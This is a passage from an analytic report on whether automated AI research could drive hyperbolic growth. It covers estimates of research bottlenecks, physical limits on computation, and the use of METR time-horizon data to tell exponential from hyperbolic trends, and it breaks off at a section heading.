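They then repeated the analysis, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the company's best model. Leading models grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

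Neither estimate is very reliable. The data include only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. They acknowledge that this in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which could badly distort the second estimate.

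The two estimates reflect a disagreement about whether better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same computers. Eth and Davidson argue that it does. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the number of experiments near the frontier stays the same, because better algorithms make the leading models more demanding in the same proportion.

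Researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, this is a one-off gain. It lets a laboratory run a thousand times as many useful experiments but doesn't change the condition for a blow-up. To change that condition, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that they could learn from experiments that were smaller and smaller compared with frontier models.

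Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another reason to doubt that past gains would continue on fixed hardware. Much of the measured improvement may have come from a few innovations that help more as models get larger, and those gains would stop if models stopped growing. But Epoch also thinks that some earlier studies underestimated software progress, and correcting for this makes an explosion look more likely.

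### How many researchers can work at once

If λ is constant, Jones's equation implies that adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Even if λ is only 1/2, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements one after another. Likewise, some AI experiments can't start until others have finished.

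Trammell therefore assumes that today's tools limit how many researchers can work usefully at the same time. Better tools raise that limit, and their effect on growth depends on how fast they raise it. In a loop with λ = 1 and β = 1/2, p is 1.5. If the useful number of researchers rises at least in proportion to A, the limit makes no difference in the long run. If it rises only as A^0.75, p drops to 1.25 and the explosion is slower. If it rises only as A^0.5, p drops to 1 and growth is only exponential.

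AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share all their results. Trammell expects a large jump in the number that can work together, and still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. But the size of the jump matters less in the long run than how fast that number rises afterwards, and there is hardly any evidence about that. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

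### While people still do some of the work

The loop L = C × A begins only when AI can do all of the research. Until then, the fixed number of people can also be a bottleneck. Better technology reduces both the computing power needed to run AI and the share of research tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two effects and treats the tasks as complements, so unlimited progress on some can't fully make up for slow progress on others.

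Suppose the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 1/2 and AI does 95% of them instantly and for free. Human researchers can then all move to the remaining 5%, making research at most 400 times as fast as without AI. Making the AI cheaper can't raise this limit, but making it capable of half of the remaining tasks would quadruple it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Based on how much engineers say AI speeds up their work, the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so each doubling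 of efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

This suggests that the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself, although the gain per point seems to be rising. The result is sensitive to the return to research, which is assumed to be 1. Using the estimate of tenfold annual progress instead of threefold would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so the current 9% would already be enough.

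### Letting the hardware grow

In reality the stock of computers won't stay fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in other sectors too and let higher economic output fund more research. These feedback loops can make up for a software loop that is too weak to explode on its own. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

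Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements, but the order makes sense because a factory can build more of the same chip without new ideas. But producing chips takes longer than changing software, and uses materials and energy.

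### How far the software loop could go

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before it reaches its limit. The upper end looks high if it means running the same researcher on less computing power. Starting from the brain estimate of 10^15 operations a second, each researcher would be left with one operation every ten seconds. Much of a gain that large would have to come from better researchers instead.

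Davidson and Houlden draw values from such ranges many times and estimate a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen within one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress would. The reliability of these estimates depends on the ranges, which are guesses.

The wide range for the limit has little effect on the timing. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, and an improvement of 16 orders of magnitude takes about 53. In Eth and Davidson's eight-month series, the first 20 doublings would finish about 18 hours before the end, and the other 33 would have to fit into those hours. Training a leading model currently takes months, so the minimum generation time would almost certainly slow the loop well before those final hours.

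## Physical ceilings on computing power

Once the software on a set of computers is as good as it can be, more computing power has to come from better chips, more chips or more electricity. The laws of physics limit all of these. Computing power therefore cannot follow a hyperbola all the way to the date when the curve becomes infinite, but it could double dozens of times before reaching the physical limits.

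### The energy it takes to erase a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit (a single 0 or 1):

E = k_B T ln 2

T is the temperature in kelvin, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, is enough to erase 3 × 10^20 bits.

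The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) why erasing a bit produces heat. Erasing sets the bit to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. But the laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must be preserved elsewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, applies Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit to AI chips. An arithmetic operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits. If this is rounded up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips at the time performed about 10^13 operations per joule, which left room for a three-millionfold improvement,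 or about 22 doublings.

Cooling a computer on Earth doesn't reduce the total energy it needs. At 3 kelvin, each erasure takes a hundredth as much energy as at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the cooling saves.

Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that lose information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done without them. A computer that works this way is called reversible because it keeps enough information to run backwards, and in principle it has no minimum heat per operation. Engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than ordinary ones. But real machines make errors, and correcting an error means erasing information, so Lloyd expects every practical computer to give off some heat.

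### Energy and speed

Even a computer that gave off no heat would have a maximum speed. To flip a bit, a physical system has to change into a state that is clearly distinguishable from the old one. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to do this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin published this bound in 1998. It means that a computer can perform at most

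2E/πħ

operations per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule.

The computer has to contain this energy while it works but, unlike the energy in Landauer's principle, doesn't have to lose it. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the limit, because each one runs more slowly.

Lloyd applies the formula to an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. If all its mass took part in the computation, E would be mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, and the laptop could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly. For a kilogram of normal matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and computes with ordinary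 electromagnetic forces, he gets about 10^40 operations per second.

Lloyd's paper also shows how far Dijkstra's computer could shrink. Signals cross a smaller machine sooner, which helps when each step of a problem depends on the one before. But shrinking doesn't increase the total number of operations per second, which depends only on the machine's energy. A one-kilogram machine ten centimetres across could halve its width about 85 times before it became a black hole. Lloyd estimates that the black hole would evaporate within about 10^-19 seconds. Knowing whether it could compute anything would require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody has yet.

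### How many doublings are left

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so together they could perform about 3 × 10^22 per second. One kilogram of normal matter at Lloyd's limit would be more than 10^17 times as fast as all of them combined.

The first four rows of the table use Forethought's figures from 2025. Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, and collecting all the Sun's light would multiply that by another billion. The last two rows start from an H100, which weighs very roughly a kilogram with its packaging.

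| Limit | Possible increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule, present chip technology | 200 | 8 |
| Operations per joule, Landauer's limit | 3 million | 22 |
| Electricity for AI, solar power on Earth | 300,000 | 18 |
| Electricity for AI, all the Sun's output | 3 × 10^14 | 48 |
| Speed of one kilogram, normal matter | 5 × 10^24 | 82 |
| Speed of one kilogram, quantum limit | 3 × 10^35 | 118 |

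Computing power is the product of chip efficiency and electricity supply, so doublings in each add together. With chips at Landauer's limit, computing power could double about 40 times on Earth and about 70 times using the Sun's entire output.

The figures for a kilogram overstate the practical limit. An 8-bit multiplication takes several hundred elementary logic operations, which removes eight or nine of the doublings. Heat is a much bigger problem. If each of the 10^40 operations per second erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 160 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Approaching that speed would require almost perfect reversible computing. Conventional computers would run out of energy long before they ran out of matter.

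### Beyond the Sun

The speed of light limits how quickly anyone could reach more energy and matter. After a time t, even a civilisation that expands at the speed of light, c, has reached a volume of only

V = (4/3)π(ct)³

This volume doubles each time t increases by 26%, so each doubling takes 26% longer than the last. On a hyperbola with p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

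To keep doubling its energy supply every two years, an AI industry that already used all the Sun's energy would need a second star within two years. The nearest is 4.2 light years away. At that rate, growing from one star to all of the roughly 200 billion in our galaxy would take fewer than 38 doublings, or about 75 years, but light takes roughly 75,000 years to get from here to the galaxy's far edge. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the resources of one star as a practical ceiling, since growth beyond it would be "slow and cubic".

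Cubic growth is probably too high an estimate as well. The galaxy is a fairly thin disc, so once the expansion spans the disc's thickness, the number of stars within reach grows roughly as the square of time.

### Chips and electricity today

The AI industry is still a long way from these limits, but it could run into shortages of chips, electricity or money much sooner.

Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), but growth in new supply has slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose roughly sixfold in 2023 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Its doubling time has therefore lengthened from less than five months to nine, whereas hyperbolic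 growth would have shortened it. Bogaart and her colleagues mention signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

A lack of customers doesn't seem to be the reason. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

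Much of the growth in computing power comes from using more electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical power every ten. These rates imply that operations per watt double only about every two years. At that pace, engineers would achieve the 200-fold improvement still possible with present chip technology in about 15 years and reach Landauer's limit in about 42.

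Electricity could become scarce sooner. By mid-2026, AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI compares to New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. A constant 31 gigawatts would use about 270 terawatt-hours a year. According to the Brookings Institution, all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of global electricity. AI alone may therefore now use about 1%, and seven doublings would take its consumption above the world's entire 2024 supply.

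*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a projection by the research organisation RAND that AI data centres may need 68 gigawatts by 2027 and up to 327 by 2030. The second figure is about a tenth of the world's electricity in 2024. Modern Power Systems describes a forecast by Epoch AI and the power-industry institute EPRI that training a single leading model could take more than 4 gigawatts by 2030.

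The size of the economy also limits spending on computing power. American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking doubled from 0.7% of the country's economic output to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Six more doublings would bring it to about 90%.

These ceilings can all rise, because people can build power stations and a richer economy can afford more chips. But raising them takes years of construction, so they limit how fast computing power grows well before they limit its final amount.

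Ord lists other ceilings that might lie far below the physical ones. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible algorithm. Training data leave out much that people never put into words. The process might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that started it.

### Szabo's S-curve

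The computer scientist Nick Szabo used physical limits to argue against the idea of a singularity. He accepts that computers help people design better computers, and that the resulting growth may be exponential or even faster for a time. But under known physics, the number of available particles limits information processing, and the speed of light means that this number can grow at most with the cube of time. Szabo therefore argues that, unless someone discovers new physics, every such growth curve must eventually slow and become an S-curve or something similar. Arithmetic, accounting and typesetting each had their own burst of rapid growth, and he expects the same of other skills that computers take over.

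Szabo is right that the curve has to bend, but the cubic limit alone doesn't make it level off, because the cube of time increases forever. A true ceiling also requires the expansion of the universe to be speeding up. If it keeps speeding up, galaxies more than about 16 billion light years away are already out of reach, even at the speed of light, so the matter anyone could ever use is finite. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same physical limits to all matter and calculates the maximum number of operations it can have performed since the universe began.

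One reader replied to Szabo that Lloyd's limits are so high they might as well be infinite. Even if Lloyd were wrong by many orders of magnitude, computing power could still double many times. Another reader pointed out that the argument depends on how long "the long run" is.

How soon computing power reaches a physical ceiling depends on the shape of its growth curve. Suppose that it can double 50 more times, a number between the totals for the Earth and for the Sun. If it doubles every two years, it reaches the ceiling after 100 years. If it follows Yudkowsky's series, which also starts with a two-year doubling but becomes infinite after four years, it reaches the ceiling about a tenth of a microsecond before the four years are up.

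| Doublings left | Time to the ceiling, doubling every two years | Time to the ceiling, hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 years | 4 years minus 6 days |
| 22 | 44 years | 4 years minus 30 seconds |
| 40 | 80 years | 4 years minus 0.1 milliseconds |
| 50 | 100 years | 4 years minus 0.1 microseconds |
| 70 | 140 years | 4 years minus 0.1 picoseconds |

Raising the ceiling from 8 doublings to 70 adds 124 years to the exponential forecast but only six days to the hyperbolic one. The reply to Szabo therefore works for exponential growth, where a high ceiling means a long wait. Under hyperbolic growth, no ceiling takes long to reach, and a higher one allows far more powerful machines with little extra delay.

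This also weakens Szabo's argument as a reason not to worry about hyperbolic growth. His argument rules out computing power becoming infinite in four years, but not a 2^50-fold increase in that time, which would be more than enough to transform the world.

Nobody could keep to this schedule. Light travels about 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so there wouldn't be time for a signal to cross a large data centre, let alone for anyone to design and build a new one. The minimum generation time would have slowed growth long before then. A physical ceiling is therefore unlikely to end the hyperbolic phase, though it must end whatever growth comes afterwards.

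### A hyperbola with a ceiling

The simplest way to include a ceiling, K, in the hyperbolic equation is to add a factor that falls to zero as A approaches it:

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K)

This is the equation behind the last column of the first table in this report, where K is 1,000. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = kA(1 − A/K)

The percentage growth rate, kA(1 − A/K), at first rises in proportion to A, as it does on a pure hyperbola. It peaks when A is K/2, where its derivative, k(1 − 2A/K), is zero. The absolute increase, dA/dt, peaks later, when A is 2K/3, where its derivative with respect to A, k(2A − 3A²/K), is zero. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start and the absolute increase peaks at K/2.

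With K at 1,000 and k at 0.1 per year, as in the table, the proportional growth rate peaks at A = 500, where A doubles about every ten days. The absolute growth rate keeps rising until A reaches 667.

Integrating the equation gives the time needed to reach any level:

kt = 1/A₀ − 1/A + (1/K) ln[A(K − A₀)/(A₀(K − A))]

The first two terms are the pure hyperbola, and the last is the delay that the ceiling causes. Because that term is divided by K, a higher ceiling shortens the delay. If K is a million, A reaches half the ceiling about an hour after the original blow-up date, compared with 18 days after it if K is 1,000.

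Early data contain almost no information about the ceiling K, which affects growth only through the factor 1 − A/K. If A is 1, this factor is 0.999999 for a ceiling of a million and 0.999999999999 for a ceiling of a trillion. Telling these ceilings apart would require measuring the growth rate to within one part in a million and knowing what it would have been without a ceiling. Real measurements are much rougher. Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate.

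Suppose, generously, that an observer can detect a 10% shortfall in the growth rate. The observer can then detect the ceiling when A reaches a tenth of K, with 3.3 doublings left. If A has been doubling every two years, that is more than six years' warning. On the hyperbola with 50 doublings left, the warning is about a microsecond. An observer who waits for the growth rate to fall gets even less warning, because by then A has passed K/2 and can't double again.

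World population is a good test of this equation because its growth rate has already peaked. The peak came in 1970, at about 3.7 billion people, which would imply a ceiling of 7.4 billion. The number of people added each year should then have peaked when the population reached two-thirds of that ceiling, or 4.9 billion. It did peak in the late 1980s, at a population of around 5 billion, so the model would have looked accurate then. But the population has since passed 8.3 billion, well above the implied ceiling. Growth slowed because people had smaller families, which the equation doesn't include.

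The peak at K/2 also depends on the equation used. For a general growth law f(A), Ord suggests subtracting f(A)²/K. If f(A) is kA², the growth rate then peaks at 58% of the final level instead of half. Both versions follow the same hyperbola at first, so early measurements could not show which is right.

### Tipler's infinite computer

Frank Tipler is one of the few people to have argued that infinitely many computations could be completed in a finite time. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he argued that intelligent life could do this before the universe ended, and use the computations to bring the dead back to life in simulation.

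Tipler's theory requires a universe that stops expanding and collapses. A collapse that is faster in some directions than in others creates temperature differences that could power computers, and the available energy grows without limit as the end approaches. Lloyd's bound then sets no fixed ceiling on speed, because it does so only for a fixed amount of energy. If E rises in proportion to 1/(t* − t), where t* is now the date of the final crunch, the maximum speed, 2E/πħ, also follows a hyperbola. Each halving of the time left then allows the same number of operations, and there are infinitely many halvings before t*.

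Lloyd notes that existing theories stop working at times as short as the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds. Starting one second before the end, the time left can halve only about 144 times before it is shorter than that. The number of operations up to that point is finite, so an infinite total depends entirely on unknown physics.

Tipler's theory requires the expansion of the universe to slow down and reverse. In 1998, two teams of astronomers measured the brightness of distant exploding stars and found that the expansion was speeding up. Tipler later argued that intelligent life could stop the acceleration by annihilating enough ordinary matter, but few cosmologists have taken up the idea.

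## Measures of AI that can reach infinity with finite resources

Physical limits apply to quantities that use up matter or energy, such as chips and operations per second. Many measures of AI count something else, and some of them can reach infinity at a finite date with finite resources.

### Failures and reliability

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and its developers cut this error rate by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure is 1 divided by the error rate.

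| Year | Error rate | Reliability | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 5% | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 1% | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | infinite |

The last column is a hyperbola with p = 2 and a vertical asymptote at year 10, but nothing else in the table is infinite. The system's reliability rises linearly from 90% to 100%, at which point it stops making mistakes.

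The number of tasks per failure becomes infinite only if errors disappear completely. If the error rate halved every year, the number would double every year but never become infinite. If one task in a million always went wrong, it would level off at a million. Ord accepts that many systems never quite reach 100% success, but reaching it would not be paradoxical.

### Coordinate singularities

Physicists distinguish between two kinds of infinity. A coordinate singularity comes from how someone chose to measure something and can be removed by measuring it differently, while an essential singularity remains however it is measured.

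The slope of a ladder being raised at a steady angular speed is a simple example. The slope, which is the height divided by the horizontal distance, goes to infinity as the ladder becomes upright, while the angle passes through 90 degrees. The slope, A, satisfies dA/dt = k(1 + A²), which is very close to the hyperbolic equation.

Ord gives the black hole as an example. In 1916 the physicist Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of one with an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that other coordinates remove this infinity, though no coordinates remove the one at the centre.

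The 1960 population equation requires infinitely many people at the blow-up date, regardless of the scale used to plot population. A plot of N/(1 + N) instead of N would only reach 1 on that date, but N itself would still be infinite. In the reliability example, by contrast, no physical quantity goes to infinity on any scale.

### Logarithms and percentages

Chess shows which changes of scale matter. Ignoring draws, let S be a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent, so S = 4 means four wins for every loss. The Elo rating, the standard scale in chess, rises by 400 points each time S grows tenfold, so it is logarithmic in S. The share of games the program wins is S/(1 + S).

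If S doubles every year, the Elo rating rises by about 120 points a year, so the same progress is exponential in S and linear in Elo. Ord complains that some papers describe chess programs as improving only linearly, when they could equally have described the improvement as exponential.

Taking logarithms doesn't remove a blow-up, though. If S passes every finite level before t*, so does its logarithm, although the logarithm grows much more slowly. Suppose S = 1/(t* − t), with time in years. One second before t*, S is about 32 million times as large as it was a year before t*, while the Elo rating is only 3,000 points higher. Unlike S and the Elo rating, the share of games won stays finite, rising to 100%.

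Ord calls two measures "similar" if either one growing without bound implies that the other does too, so either both blow up or neither does. The odds and the Elo rating are similar, but the percentage of wins isn't similar to either.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale for AI capability makes each extra point represent the same amount of improvement, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" depend on the scale. Ord's result partly answers this objection, because it lets researchers ask about a blow-up without first choosing between a measure and its logarithm. But if a benchmark only ranks systems, a bounded score and an unbounded one preserve the ranking equally well, so even the existence of a blow-up depends on which score is used.

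A measure can also go to infinity because it covers too little. Ord considers "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the software. Unlimited effective compute would solve many problems, but current training methods work best when a computer can check the answers. A system trained this way might still do badly on tasks where a computer can't check the results.

### METR's time horizon

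The time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, resembles mean time between failures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the system itself works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

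Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take people between a second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the average (geometric mean) of the successful times became each task's length, t. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each agent:

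odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are even. If β is 1, a task twice as long as the horizon has odds of one to two, or a 33% chance of success.

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds. By March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had reached about an hour, and Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026).

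In a simple model, an agent has the same chance of going fatally wrong in each human-hour of a task. A one-hour horizon then means a 50% chance of failure per hour, and a 27-hour horizon means 2.5%. To get from a 27-hour horizon to an infinite one, developers would need to remove only the remaining 2.5 percentage points.

The model is crude. It implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% one, whereas Kwa and colleagues found that AI models' 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long. Tasks of equal length also differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon and always failed at another third.

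Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons grew through this easier range between 2023 and late 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from measuring progress by time horizon.

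### The assumption behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four coauthors published in April 2025, in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. One version of the supporting forecast assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4 months, the total is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

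This is hyperbolic growth with p of about 1.15. Counted from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in July 2028. The world's finite supply of computers doesn't rule this out, because an infinite horizon need not require infinite computing power. Critics therefore had to challenge the assumption of hyperbolic growth.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the 10% figure had little justification and that the curve soon reaches infinity almost regardless of where it starts. The arithmetic supports the second objection. From a horizon of one hour, the assumed curve takes 22 months to reach a month of human work (167 hours). From a horizon of one second, 3,600 times shorter, it takes 35 months. The lower start adds only 13 months, whereas it would add almost four years if the doubling time stayed constant at 4 months. The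 forecast therefore depends very little on what AI can do today and almost entirely on the 10% figure.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied to titotal and revised the model, but the team still defended the idea that doublings get easier. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, while going from one day to two may require more. They also argued that if AI ever matches people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some finite date. Kwa and colleagues had made the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and concluded that the long-term trend would have an asymptote at the date AGI is deployed.

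That argument supports an infinite horizon but not a hyperbola leading up to it. Companies release models one at a time, so the horizon could double every four months for years and then jump from a few thousand hours to infinity in a single release. The claim about skills is better evidence for some acceleration, but it doesn't imply that every doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

At the end of 2025 the team published the AI Futures Model. It put the full automation of coding about three years later than the original forecast had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. That assumption now looks too cautious. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to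 3 times that rate.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They now expect AI to be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Most of the simple extrapolations in the new forecast also use other measures, such as AI's research judgement and the share of research tasks it automates, so they provide little evidence about whether the 10% assumption was right.

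### Telling a hyperbola from other accelerating curves

Time horizons have grown faster in recent years. In METR's January update, the doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that it fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

Rising growth rates don't establish a hyperbola, as Ord's earlier example of monthly growth of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on shows. It roughly follows the curve

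A = e^(0.05t²)

with t in months. The growth rate is 0.1t, which equals √(0.2 ln A). The growth law is therefore f(A) = A√(0.2 ln A), which for large A rises more slowly than A log A, and even A log A doesn't produce a blow-up.

On a hyperbola, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same percentage, but on Ord's curve the percentage reduction keeps getting smaller. The first doubling on Ord's curve takes 3.7 months and the second takes 1.5, but the eleventh is only 5% shorter than the tenth, and by the hundredth the reduction is about half a percent. The total time for the doublings on Ord's curve has no upper bound.

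The table applies this to time horizons. All three curves start at one hour in March 2025. The exponential doubles every 4 months, and the hyperbola follows the 10% assumption. The middle curve has the same form as Ord's, and its initial growth rate and acceleration match the hyperbola's.

| Date | Exponential (hours) | Accelerating, no blow-up (hours) | Hyperbola (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
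| January 2026 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| November 2026 | 32 | 61 | 96 |
| September 2027 | 181 | 884 | 9,140 |
| June 2028 | 861 | 13,900 | 35 billion |
| March 2030 | 32,800 | 32 million | none |

After ten months the curves differ by less than 20%. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ranged from just under 3 hours to just over 12, so no measurement at that time could have distinguished the curves. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, found that four shapes of curve fit equally well but give very different forecasts. The horizon reaches 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if it grows exponentially, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 if ability rises quadratically with time.

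METR's comparison, on models released between 2019 and March 2025, found that an exponential fits much better than a hyperbola. This is strong evidence against a steep hyperbola. A hyperbola with p = 2 that passed through GPT-2's time horizon of 2 seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of an hour, six years later, would have reached infinity little more than a day after the second point. The comparison is much weaker evidence against p = 1.15, because the hyperbola in the table, extended backwards, reaches 2 seconds in early 2018, only a year before GPT-2.

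Newer data fit the hyperbola less well. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported is closest to the exponential's prediction. They also estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, whereas under the 10% assumption it should have fallen to about 2 months by now. Some of the shortfall in hours could come from a change in the tasks, which METR made because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old set. The doubling time is probably the better guide, because it is less sensitive to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for these errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

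A switch from one exponential to a faster one would explain the record at least as well as a hyperbola. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the November figure. The post attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

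The *AI 2027* team's public plot showed a steeper curve than the one in the table. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported in August that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter pointed out that the plotted curve required 4 hours by the end of the year. The gap looks larger on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that the scenario's 80% horizons are more than 100 times too long. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, because it would shift the whole curve down by the same factor. But Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October, which suggests that horizons on real research are growing more slowly than the scenario's.

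### What an infinite time horizon would mean

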